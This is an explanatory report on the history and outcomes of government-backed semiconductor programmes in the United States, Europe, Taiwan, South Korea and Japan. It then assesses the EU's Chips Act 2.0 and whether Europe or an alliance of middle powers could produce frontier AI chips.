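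Their other objection, which would hold even with perfect data, is that a rise in spending doesn't prove the commitment hypothesis, because sharing research can also raise spending. Suppose two companies must each spend $60 million on preliminary research before they can spend $50 million on different products, and each product would earn $100 million. Alone, each company would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million and makes a $20 million profit, and total research spending rises from nothing to $160 million. A fall in spending also doesn't prove that a subsidy is wasteful, since customers may gain from cheaper chips even if members' profits don't reflect it.

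Total savings may also be smaller than the sharing hypothesis implies. Issues in Science and Technology notes that companies must do some of their own research in the same area to understand and apply what a consortium discovers, so some duplication is unavoidable.

*Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) relied on member companies' own estimates instead of the accounts. The researchers asked companies what they had gained from a sample of finished SEMATECH projects, then calculated a rate of return on what the members had invested. Flamm and Wang explain that few members had kept track of such benefits. Where a company would not guess, the researchers entered zero, so they thought their result was probably too low. But it could also be too high, because the companies that did guess may have been the most enthusiastic. Intel believed that better production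 had saved it $200 million to $300 million, in return for about $17 million a year. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*, SEMATECH later advertised an annual return of 540%, though it had an interest in reporting a high figure.

These studies measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. A company can earn a high return on its dues by cutting its own research. Link and colleagues would count that as a success, while Irwin and Klenow would count it as an unnecessary subsidy. None of the studies measures the benefit to the country as a whole.

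Profit data only slightly support the idea that members did well. Irwin and Klenow estimate that membership raised the ratio of profits to sales by 5 to 7 percentage points, but the ratio of profits to assets by only 2 to 5. John Horrigan's doctoral study, which Flamm and Wang summarise, found that when SEMATECH announced technical advances, share prices rose for members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly moved for specialist chipmakers such as Intel. Some non-members gained too. Much of the benefit may have gone to chip buyers rather than chipmakers.

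After federal funding ended by mutual agreement in 1996, SEMATECH's members contributed more than they had before, which is the best evidence that they valued it. This fits Irwin and Klenow's view that the industry had enough reason to cooperate without public money, but it does not show that the companies would have started cooperating without that money. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who moderated the National Research Council's discussion, thought this unlikely because the government's involvement had made companies feel they had to join.

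### What brought American chipmakers back?

American companies' share of the world chip market fell to about 37% in 1988, then recovered to roughly 43% by 1993, when it passed Japan's. Moore said SEMATECH was one of many things that contributed. He also called the subsidy a very good investment, because Intel was by then paying more tax every quarter than the government had ever spent on the consortium. That comparison supports his claim only if Intel owed its profits to SEMATECH, and there are several other explanations for them.

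The dollar lost about half its value against the yen between early 1985 and 1988, which made American chips cheaper abroad and Japanese chips more expensive. At first this made the American position look worse than it was, because chips sold in Japan for yen counted for more dollars, so part of Japan's apparent lead in 1988 came from the exchange rate.

The 1986 trade agreement probably mattered more. It discouraged Japanese companies from selling below cost, and it came with a side letter about opening the Japanese market. Foreign companies, mostly American, went from about 9% of sales in Japan to 20% by the end of 1992. Japan bought around a third of the world's chips, so the increase was worth more than 3 percentage points of the world market, over half of the American recovery. Some of the increase would no doubt have happened anyway, since Japanese electronics companies increasingly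 wanted processors that only American firms made.

Intel's change of business helps explain that demand. It gave up DRAM in 1985, two years before SEMATECH existed, and concentrated on the microprocessors that ran personal computers. Microprocessors made up 29% of all American chip shipments by 1995 and more than 46% by 2004, according to Flamm (2009), *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*. American companies became strong in microprocessors, which grew faster than memory, but they did not win back the memory market that Japan had taken.

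South Korean companies took the memory market instead. Samsung started selling DRAM in the mid-1980s, when the trade agreement was keeping prices up, and by 1992 it was the world's largest producer. Its growth did little to raise the American share, but it lowered Japan's, so the United States regained first place sooner.

The timing also makes SEMATECH an unlikely main cause of the recovery. American chipmakers' profits began to recover in 1988, within months of its opening, when its production lines were still having problems. Irwin and Klenow note that better research takes at least a year to affect productivity, and that savings from sharing research would have been too small to explain the jump in profits.

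The case that SEMATECH succeeded is stronger for equipment. American toolmakers' share of the world market had also fallen behind Japan's, and Moore said it began to recover just as SEMATECH was starting to work well. By then, most of SEMATECH's money was going to those companies. Executives told the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes, that they had begun to buy more American equipment because of SEMATECH. But the timing is weak evidence, and toolmakers also benefited from the cheaper dollar and from growing sales to South Korea. American toolmakers' share of the lithography market did not recover.

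### A say over the industry's schedule

SEMATECH had its widest influence through an industry roadmap that was not in its original plan. A new generation of chips needs new lithography, materials and measuring instruments, among other things, all at the same time, and one missing piece delays the rest. In the early 1990s, SEMATECH led American chipmakers and their suppliers as they began to write a shared roadmap, which listed what each generation would require, when it should be ready and which problems remained unsolved.

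According to Flamm, new generations of chip technology had been arriving about every three years, and SEMATECH set out to shorten that to two. The first official roadmap, in 1994, still assumed three years. The next generation came a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted the two-year pace. Growing global competition was also pushing companies to move faster, so the roadmap doesn't fully explain the change, but it let hundreds of suppliers plan for the same date.

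The roadmap had no legal force. Companies followed it because a chipmaker that chose different dates might find no equipment to buy, and an equipment maker might find no customers. For example, when chipmakers planned to adopt larger wafers, 300 millimetres across, equipment makers could not afford to develop separate machines for each chipmaker's timetable. The whole industry had to change together, and SEMATECH organised the move. Some suppliers later complained that they had invested too early, because chipmakers were not ready to buy the machines when they were finished.

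SEMATECH had to stop being purely American to coordinate the industry in this way, because much of the best equipment came from abroad and a schedule that left out Japanese, European and Korean companies would have been of limited use. It began working with foreign chipmakers on the larger wafers in 1995. After 1997 the national roadmap became an international one, sponsored by industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan had meanwhile set up a new consortium modeled on SEMATECH, with Samsung as its only foreign member.

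The US government had encouraged this opening, and a 1984 law protected research consortia from the worst antitrust penalties. Without that protection, rivals could hardly have agreed on a timetable. But the government had stopped paying by the time the roadmap became international, and the companies decided what went into it. They had this influence because they bought a large share of the world's chipmaking equipment. A middle power could found a consortium with public money, but suppliers elsewhere would not follow its schedule unless its members had similar buying power.

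The roadmap was also better at speeding the industry up than at slowing it down. Flamm describes repeated calls to relax the two-year pace, which was so expensive that it hurt profits. Companies kept to the pace anyway, because none would delay a new generation while its rivals might still release theirs on time.

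## What did Europe, Taiwan and South Korea get from their public chip programmes?

SEMATECH's members could set a schedule for their suppliers because they already bought so much equipment. Europe, Taiwan and South Korea started from weaker positions, so their programmes are closer precedents for today's middle powers. In 1984 European production met about 35% of Europe's chip demand, while American companies supplied 55% and Japanese companies 10%, according to a minister's estimate in the British parliamentary record, Hansard (1985). Taiwan and South Korea mostly assembled chips for foreign companies.

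European governments tried to catch up with the leaders by developing new technology, while Taiwan and South Korea began by buying older technology and learning to manufacture it well.

### The Mega-Project

In October 1984 Philips of the Netherlands and Siemens of West Germany announced a five-year plan, the Mega-Project, to catch up with Japan in memory chips. The two companies made about half of all European chips. Wittenberg (1984), in *Philips Invests Millions in Chips*, put the cost at 1.5 billion guilders, then roughly $440 million. Each company paid a third, and the Dutch and West German governments paid the rest as grants.

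Siemens and Philips planned to develop a 0.7-micron manufacturing process together and test it on one product each. Siemens chose a 4-megabit DRAM chip. Philips chose a 1-megabit static memory chip, a faster type that needs more space for each bit. A West German official warned that without such research the country would end up in "total dependency".

The plan had critics from the start. The computing author James Martin told an audience in Amsterdam that Philips and Siemens were five years too late and that taxpayers would lose their money. IBM had shown a finished 1-megabit chip on the day the plan became public.

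Martin was at least partly right. Siemens had a 4-megabit prototype by 1987, and it was expected to be ready for production in the autumn of 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A European group developed a new computer chip*. But Siemens also licensed a chip design from Toshiba, one of the companies it was trying to catch, according to Park in the German weekly Jungle World. By 1990 Siemens had about 5% of the world DRAM market, according to Physics Today's *JESSI Wounded but Not Mortally in Retreat of Philips from SRAMs*. Philips gave up on static memory that September, after its quarterly earnings fell from about $120 million to $3 million.

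Veraart's *Mega-chipping Eindhoven* is more favourable, reporting that Philips rose within three years to first place among Europe's chipmakers and seventh worldwide. But Philips was already Europe's largest chipmaker in 1984, when Wittenberg counted it among the world's top five, and by 1990 it was only about tenth. The reorganisation that began that year eliminated 50,000 jobs worldwide. Philips did leave Eindhoven some useful things, including new laboratories and its work on lithography machines with ASML, then a small company.

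### ESPRIT, JESSI and MEDEA

The European Community had its own programme, ESPRIT, which funded joint research by companies in different countries. Twelve large electronics companies helped shape it, including Siemens, Philips, Bull of France, Olivetti of Italy and ICL of Britain. *500 Projects Are Being Tackled* (Hildebrandt, 1984) gives its first budget as 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) over five years, half from the Community and half from the companies. A larger second phase followed.

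One of ESPRIT's aims was to make Europe less dependent on American chips, but microelectronics was only one of its five fields. The others were software, information processing, office systems and factory automation. When ESPRIT ended in 1998, Europe still imported most of its advanced processors.

JESSI, the Joint European Submicron Silicon Initiative, concentrated on chips. It grew out of the Mega-Project, partly because the Dutch and West German governments were finding it hard to justify large grants to Philips and Siemens alone. Ministers launched it in 1989 under EUREKA, a framework in which companies propose joint projects and national governments choose which to support. JESSI aimed to produce chips with 0.3-micron features competitively, when 1 micron was normal. The EU's research database, CORDIS, lists 157 partners, of which 112 were French or German. The partners included makers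 of machines, materials, chips and finished electronics.

JESSI cost about $3.6 billion over eight years, according to *Competing Programs* (Howell, 2003). *Physics Today* reported in 1990 that several JESSI projects were fully funded only because the money came from ESPRIT, so adding the two programmes' budgets would count some money twice. MEDEA followed from 1997 to 2000, and its successor, MEDEA+, planned to spend €500 million a year, about 40% of it public.

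Pasquale Pistorio, who ran the Franco-Italian chipmaker SGS-Thomson and sat on JESSI's board, told Tech Monitor that the programme's members had closed the technology gap and that Europe's share of the world market had stopped falling at around 10%. By 2000, Infineon (formerly Siemens's chip business), Philips and STMicroelectronics (formerly SGS-Thomson) were all among the world's ten largest chipmakers. The German trade publication all-electronics counted this among MEDEA's results.

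These witnesses had reasons to judge the programmes generously. JESSI's partners were lobbying for more money when Pistorio spoke. Howell, who says Europe's recovery is "substantially attributed" to JESSI and MEDEA, had advised American chipmakers and was warning Washington that foreign governments were outspending it. A 1996 French analysis that Howell cites also credited a strong European market and the companies' restructuring. None of these assessments compares participants with similar companies outside the programmes, as Branstetter and Sakakibara did for Japan.

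The recovery did not last, although a German engineering association predicted in 2000 that Europe would lead the world in microelectronics by 2010. Infineon spun off its memory business in 2006 as Qimonda, which filed for insolvency in 2009 and left Europe without a major DRAM maker. Philips also sold control of its chip division in 2006, and the division became NXP. By 2020 no European company was in the top ten.

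Europe's state-backed processor makers did no better. The British government put about £50 million into Inmos, founded in 1978. The company's transputer was an early processor designed to work in parallel with many others. The government sold its stake in 1984, SGS-Thomson later bought the company, and the transputer disappeared in the 1990s. Arm, which succeeded, started as a private venture between Acorn, Apple and the American firm VLSI Technology.

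European chipmakers now mostly produce older types of chip for cars and industry, according to *Industriebeleid achter de chips* (van den Biesen and Soete, 2025), a paper for the Dutch parliament. These chips are profitable but very different from AI accelerators. When the EU passed its Chips Act in 2023, Europe's share of world chip production was still about a tenth.

### How ASML got extreme ultraviolet lithography

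Philips and the equipment maker ASM founded ASML in 1984, with support from the Dutch economics ministry. *A new innovation strategy, 1984-1988* reports that Dutch officials came to understand better why equipment makers mattered through their dealings with Philips and ASM, and that substantial support schemes followed. This money helped ASML survive as a maker of conventional lithography machines. Most of the early research on extreme ultraviolet lithography took place in Japan and the United States.

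*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) dates the technology's beginnings to 1981, when American researchers started experimenting with extreme ultraviolet light for microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT then tried using it to print circuits, but when he presented his results in 1986, the audience hardly believed him. Two years later, scientists at American national laboratories, several of whom worked on laser fusion, took up the idea.

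The US Department of Energy stopped funding the work in the mid-1990s, when the research still needed far more money. Intel kept the researchers together and in 1997 led a group of chipmakers in founding a company, EUV LLC, to continue the research. The companies committed $250 million and paid the laboratories' full costs. In return they received the rights to the resulting inventions, while the government kept free use of them for defence.

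In 1998 Europe set up a smaller consortium, Euclides, with money from the European Commission. ASML led it with Zeiss and Britain's Oxford Instruments. It worked on mirrors, their reflective coatings and the moving stages that hold a wafer in a vacuum. Zeiss and a German research institute soon made progress on the coatings, one of the harder problems.

EUV LLC had the research but needed someone to build the machines. Nikon and Canon were the obvious candidates, since they led the world market, but the US government would not let them have the technology. Intel pushed for ASML instead, though some American officials also objected to ASML. In return for joining in 1999, ASML promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55% of the parts for its future machines from American suppliers, and share what it learned in Euclides.

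In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography machines. The purchase made ASML the largest company in the industry and brought it closer to Intel, which had been one of Silicon Valley Group's main customers. The US government approved the sale after a long security review, but required ASML to sell Tinsley, a subsidiary that made precision optics.

EUV LLC had hoped for a machine in a factory by 2004, but the first products containing chips made with EUV did not reach the market until 2019. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever make money from the technology. ASML kept going with help from its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which in 2012 committed about $6 billion to ASML shares and research, far more than Euclides had cost. ASML then agreed to buy Cymer, the Californian company developing the light source, for $2.5 billion.

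Japan's experience suggests that public money was not decisive. Its government began supporting research consortia that included Nikon and Canon in 1998, but Canon had given up by 2009 and Nikon by 2011. Both companies had also bet on rival technologies that failed. The former head of EUV LLC blamed the lack of competition partly on the US government's refusal to let Japanese companies use the American research. ASML's monopoly is therefore partly a result of American trade politics, as well as Dutch engineering.

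ASML still depends on its partners. It makes only about 15% of each machine itself, by one estimate VerWey cites, and it relies on American patents and parts. Van den Biesen and Soete point out that US export law therefore gives Washington some control over ASML's sales.

### imec

Europe's other lasting success is imec, a research institute in Leuven that the regional government of Flanders founded in 1984 with about €62 million in today's currency. Around 2001, Flanders was still paying nearly half of imec's $90 million annual budget, according to Howell. By 2024, imec's revenue had passed €1 billion, most of it from companies.

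Rival chipmakers pay imec to work on manufacturing problems several years before they need the answers, and share the results. They trust imec because it sells no chips. Its neutrality also attracts equipment makers, who can test a new machine there with many future customers at once. In 2006 ASML sent one of its first two extreme ultraviolet prototypes to imec and the other to a research centre in New York State.

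According to Howell, JESSI also contributed to imec's rise. But imec doesn't give Belgium or the EU exclusive use of what it discovers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel work with it, and they do their most advanced manufacturing elsewhere. If imec turned foreign companies away, it would lose much of its income and most of its knowledge of what the leading factories need.

### How Taiwan built TSMC

Taiwan's government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 to develop technology for local industry. Three years later, ITRI paid the American company RCA about $3.5 million for an outdated chipmaking process. It sent several dozen engineers to RCA's factories to learn the process, then built a pilot plant in Taiwan. The plant was soon producing a higher proportion of working chips than RCA.

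ITRI turned its projects into companies, starting with UMC in 1980. In 1985 the government recruited Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run the institute. Chang thought Taiwan was good at manufacturing but weak in design and marketing, and proposed a company that would make only chips designed by other companies.

TSMC opened in 1987 with about 48% of its starting capital from Taiwan's government. Intel and Texas Instruments had declined to invest, but Philips paid $58 million for a 27.5% stake and supplied technology and patent licences. Wealthy Taiwanese families bought most of the rest, some reluctantly and under pressure from ministers. ITRI leased the company a nearly new plant and transferred more than a hundred staff to it.

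TSMC's process was at least a generation behind when it started, but customers could give it their designs without helping a competitor. Its growth then paid for new factories. TSMC overtook Intel's technology in about 2018, 31 years after it was founded, and by then the government's stake had shrunk to about 6%. Philips had probably made more money from its TSMC shares than from the static memory chip it was developing at home around the time TSMC was founded.

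### South Korea's memory chips

Samsung decided to make DRAM in 1983 and bought the design of its first chip from Micron. Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) followed. The companies borrowed heavily from banks that took direction from the government, and their parent groups covered early losses with profits from other businesses.

The government's joint research programme came afterwards, from 1986 to 1989. A public institute, ETRI, coordinated work by the three companies and several universities on a 4-megabit DRAM. The programme cost about $110 million, of which the government paid around 57%. The companies were fierce rivals and did much of the work separately, so the programme partly subsidised competition between them. By its end, South Korea was about six months behind Japan. Further programmes for larger chips followed.

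Siemens was developing a 4-megabit DRAM in the same years, with grants from the Mega-Project, which cost about four times as much. The two budgets aren't strictly comparable, because the Mega-Project also covered Philips's static memory and neither figure includes factories. Still, research money evidently doesn't explain why Samsung, not Siemens, came to lead the DRAM market.

Investment in factories probably explains more of it. Van den Biesen and Soete, drawing on work by the economist Daniel Gros, observe that leadership in chip production moved from Japan to South Korea and Taiwan as those countries' savings rates overtook Japan's. High savings gave companies cheap money for very expensive plants. Several European countries also saved a lot, but Europe had no single capital market to direct the money to chipmakers. The argument fits the dates, but many other high-saving countries never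 built a chip industry. It also mattered that Samsung was willing to keep building factories when prices were low and accept several years of losses.

### Comparing the results

The table applies the measures used for SEMATECH and Japan's VLSI project.

| Programme | Technical goals | Profits | World market share | Influence over industry schedules or standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-Project | Siemens succeeded; Philips gave up | Poor | About 5% of DRAM (Siemens) | Little |
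| ESPRIT, JESSI and MEDEA | Largely met in JESSI; mixed in ESPRIT | Recovered in the 1990s | Steady at around 10% of chips | Some, in mobile phones |
| ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines | Met about 15 years late | High | 100% | Strong |
| imec | Met | Non-profit | Sells research, not chips | Strong in early research |
| Taiwan (TSMC) | Met | High | 75% of foundry revenue | Strong |
| South Korea | Met | Early losses, then high | 83% of high-bandwidth memory | Strong in memory |

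There is good evidence that public programmes can build strong specialists. ASML, TSMC, imec and the Korean memory companies each do a few things better than almost anyone else. It is less certain that, as a general rule, such programmes can build followers in a known technology but cannot make a country self-sufficient.

Taiwan and South Korea began as followers, but TSMC and SK hynix now lead their fields. ASML doesn't fit the description of a follower, because nobody had ever sold a machine like the one it built. But it started from American and Japanese research and needed foreign customers to pay for the final stage.

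None of the programmes produced self-sufficiency. Even TSMC relies on Dutch machines, Japanese materials and American design software. South Korea's dependence on foreign suppliers became a problem in July 2019, when Japan tightened export controls on three chipmaking materials during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Although Samsung and SK hynix dominated the memory chip market, they had to search urgently for other suppliers.

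But this is weak evidence that self-sufficiency is impossible, because Taiwan and South Korea wanted exports and never seriously tried to be self-sufficient. European officials talked more about independence, but even JESSI's budget was small compared with the cost of a complete supply chain.

East Germany came closer to trying. Western export controls kept it from buying advanced chips, so it spent billions of marks on making its own. It presented a 1-megabit memory chip in 1988, when Toshiba had already been mass-producing an equivalent for two years. The DDR Museum estimates that each East German chip would have cost a hundred times as much as a Western one. According to Park, the country could not have made even these chips without Western equipment obtained through countries such as India and Vietnam. A planned economy under embargo is a poor model for Japan or the Netherlands, but East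 Germany shows how expensive it can be to make chips for a small, closed market.

The cases here probably make public programmes look more effective than they were, because historians and economists write much more about TSMC and ASML than about programmes that, like East Germany's, left no famous company behind. Howell observes that no country has built a lasting, world-class chip industry without substantial government help. This may well be true, but it covers only the successes. To know how often such help works, we would also need to count the governments that paid and got little, and nobody has a complete list.

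### Did any of them influence other countries' rules?

Europe did spread one set of technical rules around the world in these years, the GSM standard for mobile phones. European telephone authorities began work on GSM in 1982 and agreed its main features in 1987, two years before ministers launched JESSI. This rules out the claim, made in a French newspaper that Howell cites, that GSM had "originated within JESSI and MEDEA".

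Europe's chip industry mostly benefited from Europe's influence over phone standards, rather than creating it. European chipmakers gained a large market for phone chips because European countries adopted a single standard, while American companies used several incompatible ones. JESSI then helped the chipmakers develop the chips. European governments had gained their influence when their chip companies were weak, by acting together as regulators and customers.

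JESSI gave Europe little to bargain with. Its leading companies wanted reciprocal membership with SEMATECH, but the American side held that a consortium that received US government money should admit only US companies, Tech Monitor reported. The two organisations agreed to look for ways to cooperate, but by late 1990 their joint activities consisted mainly of "meditation, study and self-examination", according to Physics Today.

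When ASML joined EUV LLC, it accepted American conditions on where it would build and buy, and the European Commission's support for Euclides did not get ASML better terms. South Korea's success in memory chips did not protect it from other countries' trade rules either. In 2003 the United States and the EU imposed heavy duties on chips from Hynix (now SK hynix) because South Korean state banks had helped to rescue the company. In 2020 Taiwan's TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, one of its largest customers, to comply with a new American export rule.

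Having their own suppliers gave some governments more freedom to disagree with the United States. Around 2000, the United States refused to license chipmaking equipment for China that could make features smaller than 0.35 microns. Howell reports that Japan and European countries were less strict, and Chinese factories bought from them the equipment they could not get from American companies. NEC of Japan was supplying a factory in Shanghai with a 0.25-micron process. These governments could weaken an American restriction by allowing their companies to sell, but they had not persuaded the United States to change it.

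## Could Europe or an alliance now make its own frontier AI chips?

TSMC needed three decades to reach the leading edge, and a newcomer may not have that long given the pace of AI. Europe could probably design a good AI accelerator within a few years. A European plant able to make it would start pilot production in the early 2030s under the EU's schedule, and the chip would still depend on foreign memory and design software. An alliance that included South Korea could move faster, because Samsung already has much of what Europe lacks.

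### The 2023 Chips Act

The EU passed its first Chips Act after pandemic chip shortages held up European car production. The goal was to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, about twice the existing share. The Commission promised €43 billion of public and private investment but would supply only about a tenth of it, with the rest to come from national governments and companies. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* points out that a single fab can cost $20 billion and that TSMC spends more than $7 billion a year on research.

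The Act made it easier for governments to subsidise kinds of factories that Europe did not yet have. The largest was to be Intel's €30 billion plant in Magdeburg, and the German government offered almost €10 billion towards it. Intel was losing money and had few outside customers for its factories. It postponed the plant in 2024 and cancelled it in 2025, reportedly because demand was weak. Even if the plant had been built, Intel, an American company, would have decided what to make there and for whom.

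Three months before the cancellation, the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, had called for an "urgent reality check". It found the Act's targets unclear and thought Europe very unlikely to reach 20%, while the Commission itself forecast 11.7%. The auditors calculated that the Commission controlled only 5% of an expected €86 billion, whereas the world's largest chipmakers had budgeted €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023. The Commission's share comes to a little over €4 billion, which is less than TSMC's annual research budget.

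The AI boom has made the 20% goal harder to reach. Worldwide chip sales were $796 billion in 2025 and should reach $1.51 trillion in 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). Most of the growth comes from AI processors and memory, which European companies hardly make, so Europe's share could fall even if its factories produced more.

In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the European Commission counts more than €52 billion of public and private commitments to production facilities, along with five pilot lines where companies can test new processes before mass production, but concedes that "sovereignty has not yet materially improved". Much of the money is going to older types of chips. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP costs more than €10 billion, half of it German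 state aid, and will make chips for cars and industry using processes of 12 nanometres and above.

### The proposals of June 2026

The proposed Chips Act 2.0 would replace the first Act. Its most ambitious element is a plant that would combine leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging, which no EU site does today. The Commission gives this project the highest priority and suggests pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033. It also wants faster permits. Planning and permitting an advanced fab takes 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing countries, and the Commission estimates the delay adds about €625 million to the cost of a €20 billion plant.

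The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) describe a "grand challenge", a large research programme that would develop processors and accelerators "designed and, where appropriate, manufactured in the EU". "Where appropriate" means that a European company could have its chip made in Taiwan. Another possible grand challenge would cut the energy computing needs by a factor of perhaps a thousand.

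There is little new money so far. The proposal budgets about €70 million for a platform where companies would share information about supplies. The Commission will ask for money for the new plant and other strategic projects later, as part of the EU's 2028–2034 budget. This worries the chip industry, and in November its European association asked for funds that nobody could divert to other uses, in ESIA's *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026). In the same week, the EU announced €525 million for chip-design start-ups under the existing Act. European companies earn less than 1% of the world's chip-design revenue, according to Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026).

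The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on the same day as the Chips Act 2.0, addresses demand for chips. It aims to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission hopes the new data centres will use European chips, but the act does little to ensure this, since European hardware would earn only bonus points in public tenders. The Chips Act 2.0 would reserve part of some tenders for EU-owned companies, but Chandler (2026) reports in *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0* that companies from countries with an EU chip partnership would also qualify. Japan signed such a partnership in May.

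AI gigafactories are the biggest data centres in the EU's plans. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help build up to five of them, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. By June it had 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries, and in January 2026 EU governments changed the rules of their joint supercomputing body so it could support the projects. The gigafactories will almost certainly open with American-designed chips, because five of them would need half a million chips well before a European plant could make any. The Commission nevertheless presents them as part of an effort to gain autonomy in AI chips.

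Neither June proposal is law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on each text. In November 2026 the Chips Act 2.0 was still at its first reading, according to the legislative tracker BILL (2026), and the Parliament had referred it to its industry committee.

### Indispensable or self-sufficient?

The Commission has not said how self-sufficient it wants Europe to be. Its internal quality-control board rejected the first version of the impact assessment in January 2026, partly because the assessment did not define how much sovereignty the EU was seeking for each type of chip. The board approved a revised version in March but still thought it did not sufficiently address the risk of wasting money. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) found that the final version still lacked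 operational objectives.

The European Commission's *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026) discusses both keeping the EU an "indispensable player" and reducing its dependence on others. These aims call for different spending. Europe would have to fill every gap in its supply chain to be self-sufficient in AI chips, because one missing part is enough to stop production, but it needs only a few products that others cannot replace to be indispensable. An extra billion euros for research at ASML or Zeiss would help make Europe indispensable but do almost nothing to make it self-sufficient.

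The German Marshall Fund favours indispensability. It argues that European industry mostly uses older chips, so a leading-edge plant would lack local customers, as Intel's apparently did. AI data centres also need large numbers of simpler chips, for example to manage their power supply, and European companies make these well. Europe buys few leading-edge chips partly because it has so few companies that design them or run large AI data centres, so the argument about customers is partly circular. But a government can't fix that shortage of companies by building a factory first. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has also urged the Commission to put demand before supply.

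### What a European accelerator would still need

A European company that set out to rival Nvidia would depend from the start on design software from companies that must follow American export rules. The EU's planned design platform would not change this. It supports open-source tools, but the Commission has been negotiating with the major software vendors to supply the rest.

The company would then need a foundry. Intel's Irish plant makes the EU's most advanced processors, but the Commission says the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres. A leading-edge accelerator would therefore have to come from TSMC, Samsung or Intel's American factories. Its high-bandwidth memory would come from South Korea or Micron, and its packaging most likely from Taiwan. The annexes call packaging a "strategic weakness" of the EU.

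SiPearl, a French company that grew out of an EU processor project begun in 2018, finished designing its first processor, Rhea1, in 2025. The chip uses processor cores from Arm, TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan, and its high-bandwidth memory comes from outside Europe. Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor for supercomputers, which is easier to sell than an AI accelerator because much existing software already runs on Arm designs.

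Software may be the hardest part to replace. AI developers usually write programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks a model into standard operations like multiplying two large tables of numbers. For each operation, the framework calls a routine that specialists have tuned to a particular chip. Other software divides the work among thousands of chips and moves data between them. Nvidia has been building its version of this software, called CUDA, since 2007, and most AI code works best with it. A new AI chip may have faster specifications than Nvidia's and still be less useful because its routines are slower or a common operation doesn't work.

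Graphcore, a British company, raised about $700 million and designed an accelerator that differed greatly from a GPU, but few customers were willing to adapt their software to it. SoftBank bought the company in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million. Google succeeded with its TPUs largely because it was its own first customer and could rewrite its own programs. No European AI developer buys enough chips to be that kind of customer for a European designer.

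Other middle powers make most of the missing hardware. Rebellions, a South Korean accelerator designer, sells a chip that Samsung fabricates on a 4-nanometre process and combines with its own high-bandwidth memory. Samsung uses Dutch lithography machines and Japanese materials to make it. An alliance of the EU, Japan and South Korea could therefore produce a modern AI chip without Taiwan, though not one that matches Nvidia's best. The alliance would still use American design software, and the chip would still fall under the US foreign direct product rule.

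*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies can't overcome American dominance of AI on their own. But the countries that could contribute most to an alliance have the least reason to join. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks South Korea, Japan and Britain would be unreliable partners in a project that Washington opposed, because they depend on the United States for their security. Without South Korea, the alliance would lose its supply of memory chips and its only working leading-edge foundry.

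### Rapidus

Japan is already attempting what the EU plans. Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips. At the time, Japanese companies' most advanced processor factories used 40-nanometre technology, which was more than a decade old. The founders invested only ¥7.3 billion (about $50 million). The Japanese government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion by 2025 and planned to raise this to ¥2.9 trillion. Rapidus expected to need around ¥5 trillion (more than $30 billion) before it could produce in volume.

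Like Taiwan in the 1970s, Rapidus started with an American process. It licensed 2-nanometre technology from IBM, sent engineers to IBM's research site in New York State to learn it, and joined imec's research programme. Its pilot line in Hokkaido began operating in April 2025 and had made working transistors by July. Volume production is due in 2027, five years after the company's founding.

This fast progress suggests that a country with enough money, a willing licensor and access to ASML's machines can get a modern process working in about three years. But much work remains between a working transistor and a profitable factory. Even Samsung, with decades more experience, has trouble with yield and finding customers.

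Rapidus hopes to avoid competing directly with TSMC by making smaller batches more quickly. Preferred Networks is a prospective customer, and about 30 private companies invested some ¥170 billion in early 2026, so Japanese industry takes Rapidus more seriously than the founders' first payment suggested. If Rapidus wins regular orders by about 2028, the EU's plan will look much more realistic. Europe would still have to find a company to license it a process, and Rapidus is hardly independent of the United States, since its own process came from IBM.

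### What $500 billion would buy

The best-known estimate of what it would cost middle powers to build their own frontier model comes from an essay by Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, who puts it at about $500 billion over four years. Leicht admits that the numbers "might be off by a lot" and claims only the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
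| Payments and subsidies to limit opposition at home | 80 |
| Staff, including pay to attract researchers from American companies | 65 |
| Existing supercomputers and rented compute for the first months | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to American AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

None of this pays for a chip factory. The project would buy its chips from Nvidia, so the US government could stop it by refusing export licences. Leicht says the alliance should threaten to withhold lithography machines and memory in return. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht added that Washington would have less to fear from cutting off Europe than from cutting off China, because Europe would be left without chips instead of responding by making its own within five years.

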